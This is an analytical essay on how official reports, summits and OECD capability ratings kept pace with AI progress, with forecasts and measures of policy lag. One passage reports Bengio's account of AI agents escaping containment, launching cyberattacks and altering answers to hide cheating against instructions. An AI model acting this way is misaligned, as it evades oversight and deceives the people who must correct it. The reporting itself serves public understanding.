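The case for rapid progress rested mainly on trends in compute and algorithmic efficiency. Compute for training the leading models had grown about fourfold a year, and algorithms had become 1.5 to 3 times as efficient each year. The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI estimated that, if these trends continued, some models at the end of 2026 would use 40 to 100 times as much training compute as the largest models published in 2023, and use it 3 to 20 times as efficiently. Multiplying the two ranges gives the equivalent of 120 to 2,000 times as much compute. Several leading companies were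 betting that this growth would be enough to produce rapid progress.

Extremely rapid progress would require the trend itself to speed up, and the most likely cause was AI doing AI research. DSIT had already noted that models were helping researchers write code, produce training data and improve model designs, and that more automation could leave less time to prepare for the risks.

OpenAI released its first reasoning model four months after the interim report, and neither camp had quite described it. The model's gains came partly from a new training method, which fits the view that scaling alone was not enough. But the method arrived quickly and worked on the models that scaling had produced, so progress did not slow.

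Later editions kept the wide range of forecasts. In the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition, contributors still expected anything from slow to extremely rapid progress. After two years of new evidence, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) described three possible paths to 2030, in which progress levels off, continues at its current rate, or accelerates sharply if AI begins to speed up AI research.

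### Mathematics, software and biology

The experts changed their minds much more about what AI could already do.

| Date of assessment | Mathematics | Long software tasks | Help with biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 (British paper) | Solves high-school competition problems, unreliably | Writes working programs; agents get stuck in loops | Unclear whether models add anything to a web search |
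| May 2024 (interim report) | Scores highly on university entrance exams | Writes short programs | No clear evidence of more help than the internet gives |
| January 2025 | Much better at tests of scientific reasoning | Cannot carry out projects lasting several days alone | One model sometimes plans better than experts with internet access |
| February 2026 | Gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems | Reliably completes some half-hour tasks | Several developers could not rule out meaningful help to novices |

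AI systems' mathematical abilities advanced between editions of the report. The January 2025 edition was finished in early December 2024, and later that month OpenAI published early results for o3, the successor to o1. Bengio added a note to the front of the report, saying that o3 had outperformed many human experts on some of the hardest tests and had passed a test of abstract reasoning that he had thought out of reach. Within seven months of those results, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for school pupils.

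Bengio's team then began to publish shorter updates. In the first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (October 2025), he wrote that the field was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". He attributed the recent gains to new training techniques that let systems reason step by step and work on their own for longer. A second update, in November, covered safeguards rather than capabilities.

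The February 2026 report's half-hour figure for software tasks was soon out of date. It appears to refer to tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. METR's estimate for the best public model that month was 12 hours at a 50% success rate and two to three hours at 80%, and even the lower estimate is at least four times the report's figure. By June, the Government Office for Science was citing early signs that models could do coding tasks that take people weeks, whereas in January 2025 the experts had said AI could not complete projects of several days alone.

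The biology assessments changed more slowly because the evidence is harder to get. To measure how much a model helps, researchers have to compare people who use it with people who have only the internet. In 2023 British officials noted that studies did not yet make this comparison. By May 2024 a few had, and they showed no clear advantage for people using a model. By January 2025 a model had sometimes written better plans for making a weapon than experts who could search the web, but experts emphasised that actually making one still takes considerable skill and resources.

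In 2025 developers began to treat uncertainty as a reason for caution. That May, Anthropic added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help novices, and other developers did the same with theirs. Failing to rule out such help is weaker evidence than showing that a model provides it, but these decisions show that the burden of proof had moved. The experts were looking for evidence of danger in 2024, and by 2026 they were reporting that companies could not find enough evidence that their models were safe.

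The evidence on AI-enabled hacking changed just as much. In May 2024 the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI found no substantial evidence that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks. In 2025 Anthropic reported a Chinese espionage campaign in which AI had done 80% to 90% of the work. The Government Office for Science cites the case among its evidence on malicious use.

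### The dispute over extreme risks and present harms

Days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in a letter that the meeting neglected people already affected by AI, such as workers dismissed by an algorithm. British officials knew this argument and recorded in the main paper the view that a focus on extreme risks distracts from present harms. In the UK government's annex on future risks, they wrote that concentrating on unpredictable risks "at the expense of clear near-term risks" would be inefficient.

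The critics argued that researchers can measure bias in a hiring system today but cannot test claims about systems that do not exist. They also argued that ministers have little time, and that attention to a catastrophe that may never happen can crowd out ordinary injustices. The annex responded to the second point that the two kinds of risk overlap, so work on today's harms also prepares for some future ones. DSIT gave the example of a model that discriminates. Its developers did not intend that behaviour, which makes bias a kind of alignment problem.

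*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the January 2025 report, criticizes that way of thinking because the experts concentrated on technical fixes and a reliable system is not necessarily a safe one. For example, software that ranks welfare claimants consistently can still do harm if the office using it allows no appeals. The experts had deliberately left policy out of their report, but this still leaves a gap. British officials had written in the annex that technical measures alone could not make AI safe.

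The criticism that these texts neglected present harms applies less to the interim report than to the Bletchley summit. Of the 13 risks with their own sections in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, only hacking, dangerous science and loss of control are usually called extreme. The others include fake content, bias, copyright infringement, and risks to privacy, jobs and the environment. The report describes bias as "well-evidenced" and the likelihood of the extreme risks as a matter of debate. The Bletchley Declaration also mentions bias, privacy and fairness, but uses urgent language only for frontier AI.

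Since then the evidence about control has changed. In September 2026 Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating, all against instructions (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). These incidents do not meet the 2024 experts' definition of loss of control, which requires that society can no longer constrain a system even when it is clearly causing harm, but they mean the objection that such behaviour is purely hypothetical no longer holds.

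They do not answer the critics' point about attention, which is now stronger. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped the separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. They did so partly to complement the UN's new scientific panel, which has a wider remit and which Bengio also co-chairs, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

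### Paris and New Delhi

The summits moved in the opposite direction from the report, as their titles show. The AI Safety Summit of 2023 was followed by the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later.

In Paris, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. It covers access for poorer countries, jobs, energy use and market concentration. Critics of Bletchley had wanted some of these subjects addressed. The signatories called for safe and trustworthy AI, but the statement does not mention catastrophic harm or the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul. France also wanted to attract investors, and President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of planned spending on AI.

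The United States and Britain were the only participants that did not sign the statement, according to the Government Office for Science. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his Paris speech, while the British government said the statement did not deal adequately with national security. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

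India organised the 2026 summit around people, planet and progress. The summit's declaration is mostly about spreading AI's benefits, through wider access to computing, skills and uses in public services, and treats safety as one of several conditions for adoption. The United States and China both endorsed it, although China had not joined the ministers' agreement in Seoul.

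## The OECD's expert ratings and forecasts of what AI can do

In 2016, staff at the OECD's education research centre began asking computer scientists for numerical ratings of what AI could do, whereas the later scientific reports that grew out of the Bletchley summit described experts' disagreements in words. The staff took a test that the OECD gives to adults and asked the experts whether AI could answer each question. The exercise also produced forecasts with a specific year and percentage, which are rare in official documents.

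### Rating AI question by question

PIAAC, the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, measures literacy and numeracy among people aged 16 to 65 about once every ten years. People answer questions about everyday texts such as job adverts, e-mails and newspaper articles, or do sums with figures from a table or a map. The OECD places questions and people on the same scale, from below Level 1 to Level 5. Someone in the middle of Level 3 gets about 67% of Level 3 questions right.

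The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) covers two rounds of ratings. In 2016, 11 computer scientists met for two days and rated whether AI could answer each question as yes, no or maybe. In December 2021 a panel of 11, six of whom had taken part in 2016, rated 57 literacy and 56 numeracy questions online, on a scale from 0% (AI cannot do it) to 100% (AI can do it). They then discussed the results for four hours. They could change their answers afterwards, but none did. In September 2022 four specialists in mathematical reasoning rated the numeracy questions again.

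The OECD asked the experts to imagine a research team that spent a year and a million dollars adapting existing techniques to the test, rather than to judge a particular product. The experts therefore had to judge what those techniques could do after that work, as well as what they could already do.

A test written for people can also mislead when it is used to rate AI. In one numeracy question, people count packaged bottles in a picture. Adults find this easy, and the arithmetic is easy for AI too. But the experts gave AI its lowest rating on this question because the packaging made many of the bottles unrecognisable to it, so the rating reflected image recognition more than numeracy.

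OECD staff counted a question as solvable by AI if more experts said yes than no, leaving out the maybes. AI's score is the share of questions counted as solvable, which can differ a great deal from the share it would answer correctly. If six of 11 experts said yes to every question and five said no, AI would score 100%, although the experts' individual ratings would average 55%. The OECD compared these scores with adults' average chances of answering correctly, so the comparison is only rough.

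### Literacy, 2016 to 2021

Between the two rounds, the share of literacy questions that the experts thought AI could answer rose from 55% to 80%. The gain was largest on the hardest questions, at Levels 4 and 5, from 20% to 70%. An average adult would answer about 50% of the whole test correctly, and a Level 4 adult 86%. About nine in ten adults in the participating OECD countries are at Level 3 or below, so the experts rated AI above most adults.

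The OECD attributes the rise to large language models trained in advance on huge amounts of text, which arrived in 2018 with systems such as OpenAI's first GPT. In the second round, the experts often had GPT-3 in mind.

Part of the rise could have come from replacing five of the 11 panel members. The six who took part twice give a better comparison, because each applied roughly the same standards both times. Their majority view rose even more, from 48% to 85%. Only one, Vasile Rus of the University of Memphis, gave lower ratings than in 2016. He said he had imagined a more general system the second time, one that could handle literacy tasks as flexibly as a person.

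The OECD reports that the average ratings from its small sample of six people rose by a statistically significant amount (t = 2, p = 0.05). That p-value is for a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that ratings could only rise. A two-sided test gives about 0.10. But the direction of the change is hardly in doubt, since language models improved a great deal in those years.

### Why rated numeracy fell

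Experts rated AI as able to answer 80% of the numeracy questions in 2016 and 66% in the second round. The share fell by 35 percentage points for questions at Levels 4 and 5. Nobody on the panel thought AI had become worse at arithmetic. The OECD concluded from the discussions that AI's numeracy had probably changed little, because few researchers had worked on problems that mix mathematics with everyday language and pictures.

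The fall happened mainly because the experts understood the task in different ways. One question shows a salesperson's mileage log and asks how much the company should pay back for the last trip, which only requires multiplying the miles by a rate and adding a fixed daily amount. Some experts thought developers could train an existing system on similar tables, so they said AI could answer the question. Others noted that the OECD had asked them to imagine one system for the whole numeracy test, which would also have to read maps, charts and photographs. They doubted that anyone could build such a system, so they said no even to questions that were easy on their own.

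For example, Rus's average rating dropped from 70% to 2%. He again explained the change by saying he had a more general system in mind. The table gives the average numeracy ratings of everyone who took part twice.

| Expert | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Ken Forbus | 51% | 98% |
| Art Graesser | 21% | 59% |
| Ernest Davis | 19% | 48% |
| Jim Spohrer | 91% | 98% |
| Jerry Hobbs | 98% | 95% |
| Vasile Rus | 70% | 2% |

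The mean of these six ratings rose from 58% to 67%, or from 56% to 80% without Rus. So the fall in the overall score depended partly on who was on the panel. The two most optimistic members in 2016 did not return, and newcomers gave the two lowest ratings in 2021.

The majority rule magnified these differences. On an average numeracy question, 62% of the experts who gave a clear answer were in the majority, compared with 78% in literacy. One vote often decided whether a question counted as solvable by AI. When OECD staff averaged the ratings instead, AI's numeracy rating still fell, but by less on the harder questions.

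The OECD tried to fix the problem by consulting four specialists in September 2022 and giving them clearer instructions and nine sample questions. Their ratings still ranged from mostly negative to mostly positive. They understood the task in the same way this time and had nearly the same expectations of AI, but they interpreted the one-year budget differently. Three thought the field was moving so fast that a one-year project would probably solve the test. The fourth, who gave the most negative ratings, rated systems as they stood that month, though he agreed that AI would probably solve the test within a year.

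### Forecasts for 2026

In both rounds the OECD also asked experts to forecast what AI would be able to do in 2026. Only Davis, Forbus and Graesser did so in 2016. In the second round the whole panel did, with the four specialists each giving a single rating for the numeracy test. That round's forecasts covered five years instead of ten, because researchers are used to saying in grant applications what they will achieve in three to five years.

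| Questions | Forecast made in 2016 | Forecast made in 2021 and 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Literacy, Level 3 | 91% | 100% |
| Literacy, Levels 4 and 5 | 80% | 100% |
| Numeracy, Level 3 | 86% | 100% |
| Numeracy, Levels 4 and 5 | 40% | 100% |

The panel members who made forecasts in 2016 were the most sceptical about AI's numeracy. They expected AI in 2026 to answer 40% of the hardest numeracy questions, a smaller share than the full panel thought it could already answer in 2016.

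The experts gave their last ratings two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the OECD published them in 2023, after the release. The report has a box on ChatGPT, which the OECD says relies on a somewhat upgraded version of GPT-3. ChatGPT did not overturn the ratings, because the experts had been thinking of a closely related model. But ChatGPT made it much easier to put test questions to a real model instead of asking experts to imagine one.

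OECD staff tested AI models on questions from PISA, the OECD's test for 15-year-olds. According to *Putting AI to the test*, GPT-3.5 solved 35% of a set of mathematics tasks in November 2022 and GPT-4 solved 40% in March 2023, while students averaged 51%. Both models did better than the average student in reading and science. GPT-3.5 solved 73% of the reading questions, according to the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills*.

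PISA is a different test, but its results are a useful check on the ratings. The models' 73% in reading is fairly close to the 80% the experts had given AI on adult literacy a year earlier. In mathematics, the models scored far below the experts' 66%. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the panel had assumed a million dollars of extra work on the AI, which ordinary chatbots had not had. But the PISA results suggest that the experts who were pessimistic about numeracy had a better idea of the AI people could actually use at the time.

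Nobody seems to have published a recent model's results on PIAAC, so the forecasts can't be checked exactly. The best evidence comes from harder tests. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OECD staff, reports that AI systems now beat human experts on a set of PhD-level science questions on which they scored little better than chance in 2023. It also notes AI's gold-medal results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A system that solves those problems should have no trouble with simpler tasks such as a mileage claim.

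The 2016 forecast was therefore too low, most clearly for numeracy. It looked too low within five years, when the six returning experts, including all three forecasters, rated AI at 60% on the hardest numeracy questions. The forecast of 2021 and 2022 was much better and is probably right in substance, especially for literacy. But "all" is a strong claim, because models occasionally make mistakes on easy questions. They are also more likely to fail at interpreting a picture, such as the one with the packaged bottles, than at the arithmetic.

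The four specialists were probably too early in expecting AI to solve the numeracy test by about September 2023. GPT-4 was still behind the average student in PISA mathematics in March 2023. A purpose-built system might have done better, but nobody seems to have built one.

### Nine abilities on five levels

PIAAC covers two of the many skills people use at work. On 3 June 2025 the OECD released a first, beta version of a broader set of ratings, the AI Capability Indicators. The project took five years and involved more than 50 experts, including Davis's and Forbus's fellow panellists from the PIAAC work. Each indicator describes one human ability on a five-level scale. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 means that AI can do everything people can do with that ability.

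The ratings show the state of the art in November 2024. The last column gives the main limits the experts saw, according to the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*.

| Ability | Level | What held AI back |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Weak analytical reasoning; made-up facts |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | No learning from experience as it happens |
| Creativity | 3 | Language models alone reach only level 2 |
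| Vision | 3 | Large changes in lighting or in the objects |
| Problem solving | 2 | Language models too brittle for level 3 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Unfamiliar information; judging its own knowledge |
| Social interaction | 2 | No body or sense of identity; limited social perception |
| Manipulation | 2 | Cluttered or changing surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Tasks with many steps; working with people |

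Metacognition here means keeping track of what one knows and how well one is reasoning. The team also drafted a tenth scale, for consciousness, but left it out of the release.

No single system has all of these ratings, because each rating goes to the best system of any kind. The 3 for creativity is for AlphaZero, a program that Google published in 2017 and that found surprising strategies in board games. The 2 for problem solving is for older software that plans deliveries or checks designs by following explicit rules. The OECD put language models at level 1 for the kinds of problems they could handle, and the experts did not raise that rating for the preview of o1.

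The OECD warns that AI's ratings fall in a narrow range, at 2 and 3 out of 5, partly because of how it built the scales. Past achievements are at the bottom and unsolved problems are at the top, so any state of the art would land somewhere in the middle. The steps are also unequal in size, so going from 3 to 4 may take one year for one ability and twenty for another. A rating of 2 or 3 therefore doesn't mean that AI is about halfway to human ability.

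The scales are also inconsistent about the level at which some problems should be solved. On the knowledge scale, language models should stop confidently stating falsehoods at level 5, but critical evaluation of knowledge, which ought to prevent many of these errors, is at level 3 on the metacognition scale. The OECD acknowledges the inconsistency and says it may need to harmonise the scales.

Tests existed for language and vision, but there were few for creativity and social interaction, so the OECD relied on expert judgment for those. The PIAAC ratings had the same weakness. But the indicators are easier to understand than ordinary benchmarks. A minister can understand "struggles in cluttered surroundings" without knowing what a score of 0.893 on a technical test means.

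### Three of the scales against the AI of 2026

Of the abilities the OECD rated, problem solving has changed most since the ratings. A problem's level on the scale depends largely on its wording. Level 2 covers problems in fields such as mathematics or medicine stated in the field's own terms, and level 3 covers problems stated in everyday language, like the word problems in school exams. An Olympiad problem is stated in mathematical terms, so a gold medal is evidence for level 2 at most, however hard the mathematics. Someone who knew only the ratings could easily miss an advance of this size.

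Models had also moved up the scale by 2026. They did well on word problems and on software tasks that would take a skilled person many hours. It is more doubtful that they had reached level 4, which requires everyday common sense, solving some professional problems and learning from past experience. Hobbs and colleagues cite a test that gave tasks from 44 occupations to both AI and people. Graders rated the best AI's work as good as or better than the people's 47.6% of the time. However, those tasks were precisely specified, and a level 4 system should identify the problem itself. Models did badly on a more open task, designing AI evaluations for METR.

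The OECD illustrates level 5 of its metacognition scale with an assistant that has to find a file whose name refers to an eclipse and e-mail it to someone called Jason. The assistant must decide how close a match is good enough and check whether it can access the e-mail system. In 2026 this is a routine task for an AI agent with access to a user's computer. The example for level 3 is a robot that has to work out how to open a door with an unfamiliar handle, which is harder for today's machines. The experts probably focused on how much self-monitoring each task needs and gave less weight to whether it happens on a computer or in the physical world.

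The language scale has the same ordering problem. The OECD lists dialogue as a typical task for level 4 and structured reasoning as one for level 5. But people had been holding conversations with ChatGPT for two years when the experts placed it at level 3, and models have improved most at structured reasoning since then. The level 4 requirement to handle many languages, including those with little written text to train on, still fits the scale. Hobbs and colleagues report that AI's reasoning gets substantially worse in such languages.

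These cases arise because each level combines several abilities that the experts expected to arrive together, whereas AI has acquired some from the upper levels while still lacking others from the lower ones. This complicates the suggestion in the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* that level 5 on every scale could serve as a measure of artificial general intelligence. By that measure, a system that did most office work better than people would still be far from general intelligence if it could not open an unfamiliar door. The definition may be sensible, but a government that waited for the score to rise would get little warning that AI could do most office work.

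### The full version and the occupation measure

The OECD promised to update the ratings at the beginning of 2026. *From PISA to AI*, an OECD post from the time of the release, said that the next edition would include ratings of reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek's R1. The OECD also planned to survey experts monthly from 2026, modelled on a University of Chicago panel of economists, and to work on new tests from 2027. It planned to follow the beta with a first full version once it had feedback and a regular method for updates.

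By early December 2026 the OECD does not appear to have published the update or the full version. Its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, which drew its first comments in February, still called the indicators a beta version and named keeping them up to date as a priority for the year. The published ratings therefore describe AI as of November 2024, before o3. Leading models' scores on a set of PhD-level science questions rose from about 75% in December 2024 to 85% in 2025, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, so the ratings began to go out of date almost immediately.

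The delay matters because the OECD has begun to use the ratings in other work. In a paper on occupations, the OECD (2026) compares the abilities each job requires with the levels AI has reached, and combines the differences into an AI Capability Gap index. A small gap means AI is close to meeting the job's requirements, which the OECD treats as high exposure. The aim is to help governments think about work, skills and education over the next five to ten years.

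According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, office and administrative jobs have the smallest gap between what AI can do and what the job requires, followed by production work, food preparation and serving, and sales. Jobs that depend on judgment, dealing with people or irregular physical work have larger gaps. The OECD stresses that the index does not predict job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and employers' choices.

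Food preparation ranks surprisingly high, given that the OECD rates AI at only level 2 on handling objects. This is probably because the index adds up gaps across all nine abilities. A kitchen job that requires little creativity, language or problem solving would then have a small total gap, even if AI lacks an ability essential to the job.

If the index uses the published ratings, its "current AI" is the AI of late 2024. An update would probably narrow the gap most for jobs that rely on language and reasoning, where models have improved fastest. Some lawyers and analysts might then look more exposed than they do in the present figures.

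### Four paths to 2030

In a February 2026 working paper, Hobbs and colleagues used the indicators to describe where AI might go next. The paper covers evidence up to October 2025. Its writers, staff from the OECD's foresight and AI teams, interviewed experts, reviewed research and extended past trends. It does not represent the official views of member countries. Like the British government's scenarios for the same year, theirs have no probabilities attached.

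| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | What it needs from people |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Tasks that take people hours, with unreliable results | Detailed prompts, context and checking |
| Progress Slows | Well-defined tasks that take people hours or days | Clear tasks and review of important decisions |
| Progress Continues | Many professional tasks on a computer that take people a month | General directions and limits |
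| Progress Accelerates | Matches or surpasses people in cognitive tasks | Collaboration where necessary |

Each scenario has two variants with different scores on the nine indicators. The variants of Progress Continues are Digital Only AI and Forgetful AI. The variants of Progress Accelerates are artificial general intelligence and superintelligence.

Hobbs and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too weak to rule out any of the four, and the experts they consulted agreed. One key question is why larger models do better. Some researchers think that models work mostly by memorising and blending what they have read, and that their enormous knowledge hides weak reasoning. If so, adding data and compute will stop improving the models at some point. Others point to evidence that advanced models carry out at least some steps of real reasoning, in which case progress could continue for longer.

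Another key question is how long developers can keep expanding the training that produces reasoning models. This training started small, so developers could increase it very quickly at first. Hobbs and colleagues expected its growth to slow by 2026, when the compute it used would approach the total available for training. They were forecasting compute rather than ability, and METR's measurements of ability showed no slowdown by November 2026.

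The scenarios for 2030 range from a plateau at the level of late 2025 to AI that broadly surpasses people, so almost no outcome could show the paper to be wrong. This breadth helps a ministry test a policy against very different futures. It helps much less with setting priorities, because a ministry can't work out which future deserves more money just from reading that both extremes are plausible.

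METR's time horizons give a rough idea of where AI stands among the four. Hobbs and colleagues cite METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete half the time had been doubling every seven months. At that rate, o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 would have grown to about five hours by February 2026. The best public model that month reached about 12 hours, which implies a doubling about every 3.7 months.

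Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the scenarios with the length of the tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. For the best model of February 2026, that length was two to three hours. It would have to double six more times to reach the 160 hours, about a month of work, in the Progress Continues scenario. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach 160 hours in the second half of 2029, in time for the scenario. At the faster pace, it would do so around the end of 2027.

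These dates depend on one software trend continuing, and the Progress Continues scenario also covers many other kinds of professional work, where AI may improve more slowly. But AI was already improving faster on this measure than the trend available to Hobbs and colleagues. Their lowest scenario, Progress Stalls, has also become hard to defend for software, because it assumed that capabilities would stay largely where they were in late 2025, and METR's time horizons have grown a great deal since then.

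Hobbs and colleagues used the indicators' ratings from late 2024 as the baseline for their scores, although their evidence ran to October 2025. They also relied on the indicators for their list of areas where people still do better than AI, including creativity, metacognition and solving new problems. A government that uses the four scenarios is therefore relying partly on expert judgments made before o3, and the OECD's overdue update would change the starting point of all four.

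## How far each document trailed the technology

In late 2026 the OECD was still publishing AI ratings from November 2024. It had earlier been slow to update its definition of AI, which did not include the word "content" until November 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT and nearly three and a half years after GPT-3. The lag between an advance in AI and the official response depends on which advance one counts from and on what one accepts as a response.

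### Three ways to date a response

The easiest date to find is the first mention of a new capability in an official document. G7 leaders mentioned generative AI in May 2023, when they agreed to take stock of it. A stricter test is whether governments have agreed to change a definition or add a request that would make little sense without the capability. The OECD's 2023 definition and the G7 code of conduct both meet this test. The strictest test is whether companies have a duty to do something about the capability from a certain day.

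EU governments mentioned generative AI in a November 2021 draft, but duties for providers of general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2025, according to *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly report on AI. Fines became possible a year later, almost five years after the draft.

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), an article about AI in robots and other machines, divides the delay differently, into observational, institutional and distributive lags. It proposes measures for them, such as how late reports arrive and how long institutions take to respond. Published texts are a poor guide to observational lag because they show when governments agreed on something, not when an official first noticed the problem.

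*Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) looks at the nearly three years between the Commission's proposal of the AI Act in April 2021 and the Act's approval in March 2024. Negotiators rewrote the bill during that period to cover newer models, so it is not a lag in the same sense.

### The dates side by side

The table covers responses to general models that produce text or other content on request. It gives the number of months, rounded to the nearest whole month, from OpenAI's publication of GPT-3 on 28 May 2020 and its release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to each document. A minus sign means the document came before ChatGPT. Some officials probably spoke about such models earlier than the mentions listed.

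| Date | Document | Response | Months from ChatGPT | Months from GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 Nov 2021 | UNESCO Recommendation | Agreed text | −12 | 18 |
| 29 Nov 2021 | EU, Slovenian draft of the AI Act | Mention | −12 | 18 |
| 25 Nov 2022 | China, deep synthesis rules | Agreed text | 0 | 30 |
| March 2023 | UK white paper | Mention | 4 | 34 |
| May 2023 | G7 leaders' communiqué | Mention | 6 | 36 |
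| August 2023 | China, Interim Measures in force | Duty | 9 | 39 |
| 30 Oct 2023 | G7 code of conduct | Agreed text | 11 | 41 |
| 30 Oct 2023 | US Executive Order 14110 | Duty to report | 11 | 41 |
| 1 Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Agreed text | 11 | 41 |
| 8 Nov 2023 | OECD definition | Agreed text | 11 | 41 |
| 21 March 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution | Agreed text | 16 | 46 |
| 3 May 2024 | OECD principles | Agreed text | 17 | 47 |
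| 1 August 2024 | EU AI Act in force | Agreed text | 20 | 50 |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe convention opens for signature | Agreed text | 21 | 51 |
| November 2024 | G20 leaders' declaration, Rio | Mention | 24 | 54 |
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models | Duty | 32 | 62 |
| 2 August 2026 | EU fines for breaking those duties | Enforceable duty | 44 | 74 |

The General Assembly's resolution counts as a response because it encourages watermarks and labels that help people recognise AI-generated content. The Council of Europe's convention counts because it uses the OECD's new definition. No signatory had ratified the convention by March 2026, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026), so it had not yet created any duties.

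### What changes with the starting point

GPT-3 came out 30 months before ChatGPT, so counting from GPT-3 adds 30 months to every figure. The documents stay in the same order, but the gaps between them become much smaller relative to the totals. The OECD took twice as long to change its definition as G7 leaders took to mention generative AI if the count starts at ChatGPT, but only about 16% longer if it starts at GPT-3.

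Which bodies belong in the comparison also depends on the starting point. UNESCO's members and the Chinese regulators finished before ChatGPT was released, so they cannot have been responding to it. If the lag is measured from GPT-3, UNESCO is the fastest body in the table. Counting from GPT-2, in February 2019, the OECD definition took almost 57 months.

The lag can reasonably be measured from either GPT-3 or ChatGPT. GPT-3 is the better starting point for judging whether officials were following the research, because anyone could read about it in 2020. But OpenAI kept a waiting list for access until November 2021, and few people outside the field had any reason to want a rule about it. ChatGPT is the better starting point for judging how quickly governments responded once the public was using the technology, even though specialists had been trying weaker versions for years.

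### What changes with the way of dating

The order depends on how the documents are dated. The EU was about 18 months ahead of the G7 by date of first mention but nine months behind by date of agreed text, because the G7 published its code while EU negotiators were still arguing about the Act. A ranking by duties on companies would include only the EU, since the G7, the G20, the OECD and the UN cannot impose them.

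Even with a single way of dating, the lag depends on which milestone or document one counts. The AI Act's lag is 12 months to the political agreement of December 2023, 15 to Parliament's approval and 20 to its entry into force. The G7's lag falls from 11 months to under six if one counts its May 2023 communiqué as a full response. The communiqué was an agreed text, but on generative AI it only started a discussion.

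President Trump revoked the American reporting requirement less than 15 months after President Biden ordered it. A table of first dates shows that the United States acted early but not that the requirement was later revoked.

### Texts that do not fit the count

Some drafting began before ChatGPT's release. The OECD worked on its new definition for a full year, slightly longer than the lag between the release and the definition. By the same count, EU governments' common position on the AI Act would have a lag of six days, which is absurd because ambassadors had settled the text before the release. The 17-month lag for the OECD principles is misleading for a different reason. Their review was already due by May 2024, so the lag depended on how long before that deadline ChatGPT happened to be released.

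Lag is also hard to measure for early texts. UNESCO's Recommendation came out 18 months after GPT-3, but its experts dated their first version 13 days before GPT-3's release and may not have been responding to any particular model. Other texts described abilities that no model had yet shown. The G7 asked developers in 2023 to look for self-replication, and the British government wrote about non-aligned artificial general intelligence in 2021. Nobody can calculate a lag for an ability that has not arrived, and counting these passages as zero lag would be as arbitrary as leaving them out.

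The G20 principles still had their 2019 wording when leaders met in Rio, so the lag for an update was at least 24 months, and an update may never come. Statisticians call such an observation censored because the event had not happened by the end of the observation period. Leaving it out makes governments look faster than they were. The first agreed texts after ChatGPT took 11 months each at the G7 and the OECD, 16 at the General Assembly and 20 in the EU, an average of 14.5 months. If the G20 is included, the median of the five lags is 16 months, however long the G20 takes.

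Not every unchanged text is late, however, since UNESCO's broad wording of 2021 already covered chatbots.

### Studies of many documents at once

Researchers have begun to measure how wording changes across collections of AI policy texts. Golpayegani and colleagues studied 13 documents that the EU, the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the UN and the Council of Europe issued between 2018 and 2025. A legal researcher read six of them and identified 75 concepts, 18 of which appeared in all six. The team also ran all 13 through BERTopic, a program that groups sentences with similar meanings into topics. The team found 100 topics in the EU documents and 58 in the others, with 26 in common.

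The study's main finding about change is that EU documents moved from ethical principles towards enforcement, risk categories and technical compliance. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025), by the same group, had already found this shift using EU texts alone. Part of the shift must come from the kind of document. The early EU texts are ethics guidelines from an expert group, while the later ones are a law and the instructions for applying it, so their vocabulary would be expected to differ. Eight of the study's 13 documents are from the EU. The OECD Recommendation appears only once, under the year 2019, so the study cannot show how the OECD rewrote it.

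*Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026) comes closer to comparing versions. It pairs related Chinese AI policy documents from 1980 to 2024, including successive texts from the same agency, and uses software to classify how the later one differs from the earlier. Changes with a clear direction were more common among central government documents than provincial ones, especially under Xi Jinping. But the provinces supplied the vast majority of the pairs, so a study of national texts alone would miss most of the documents through which Chinese officials carry out policy.

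Larger collections measure coverage or attention. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* uses language models to sort more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents by the risks they address. Most of the documents are American, and the team has not finished checking the models' classifications. An earlier edition of Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* counted mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries. There were 1,557 in 2023 and 1,889 in 2024, and the 2024 total was more than nine times that of 2016. The count treats all mentions equally, whether a legislator is praising a local start-up or proposing a rule for frontier models.

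None of these projects compares the dates of its documents with the dates of advances in AI, so they can show that the wording changed, or that politicians talked about AI more often, but not how long a response took.

### Old evidence in new documents

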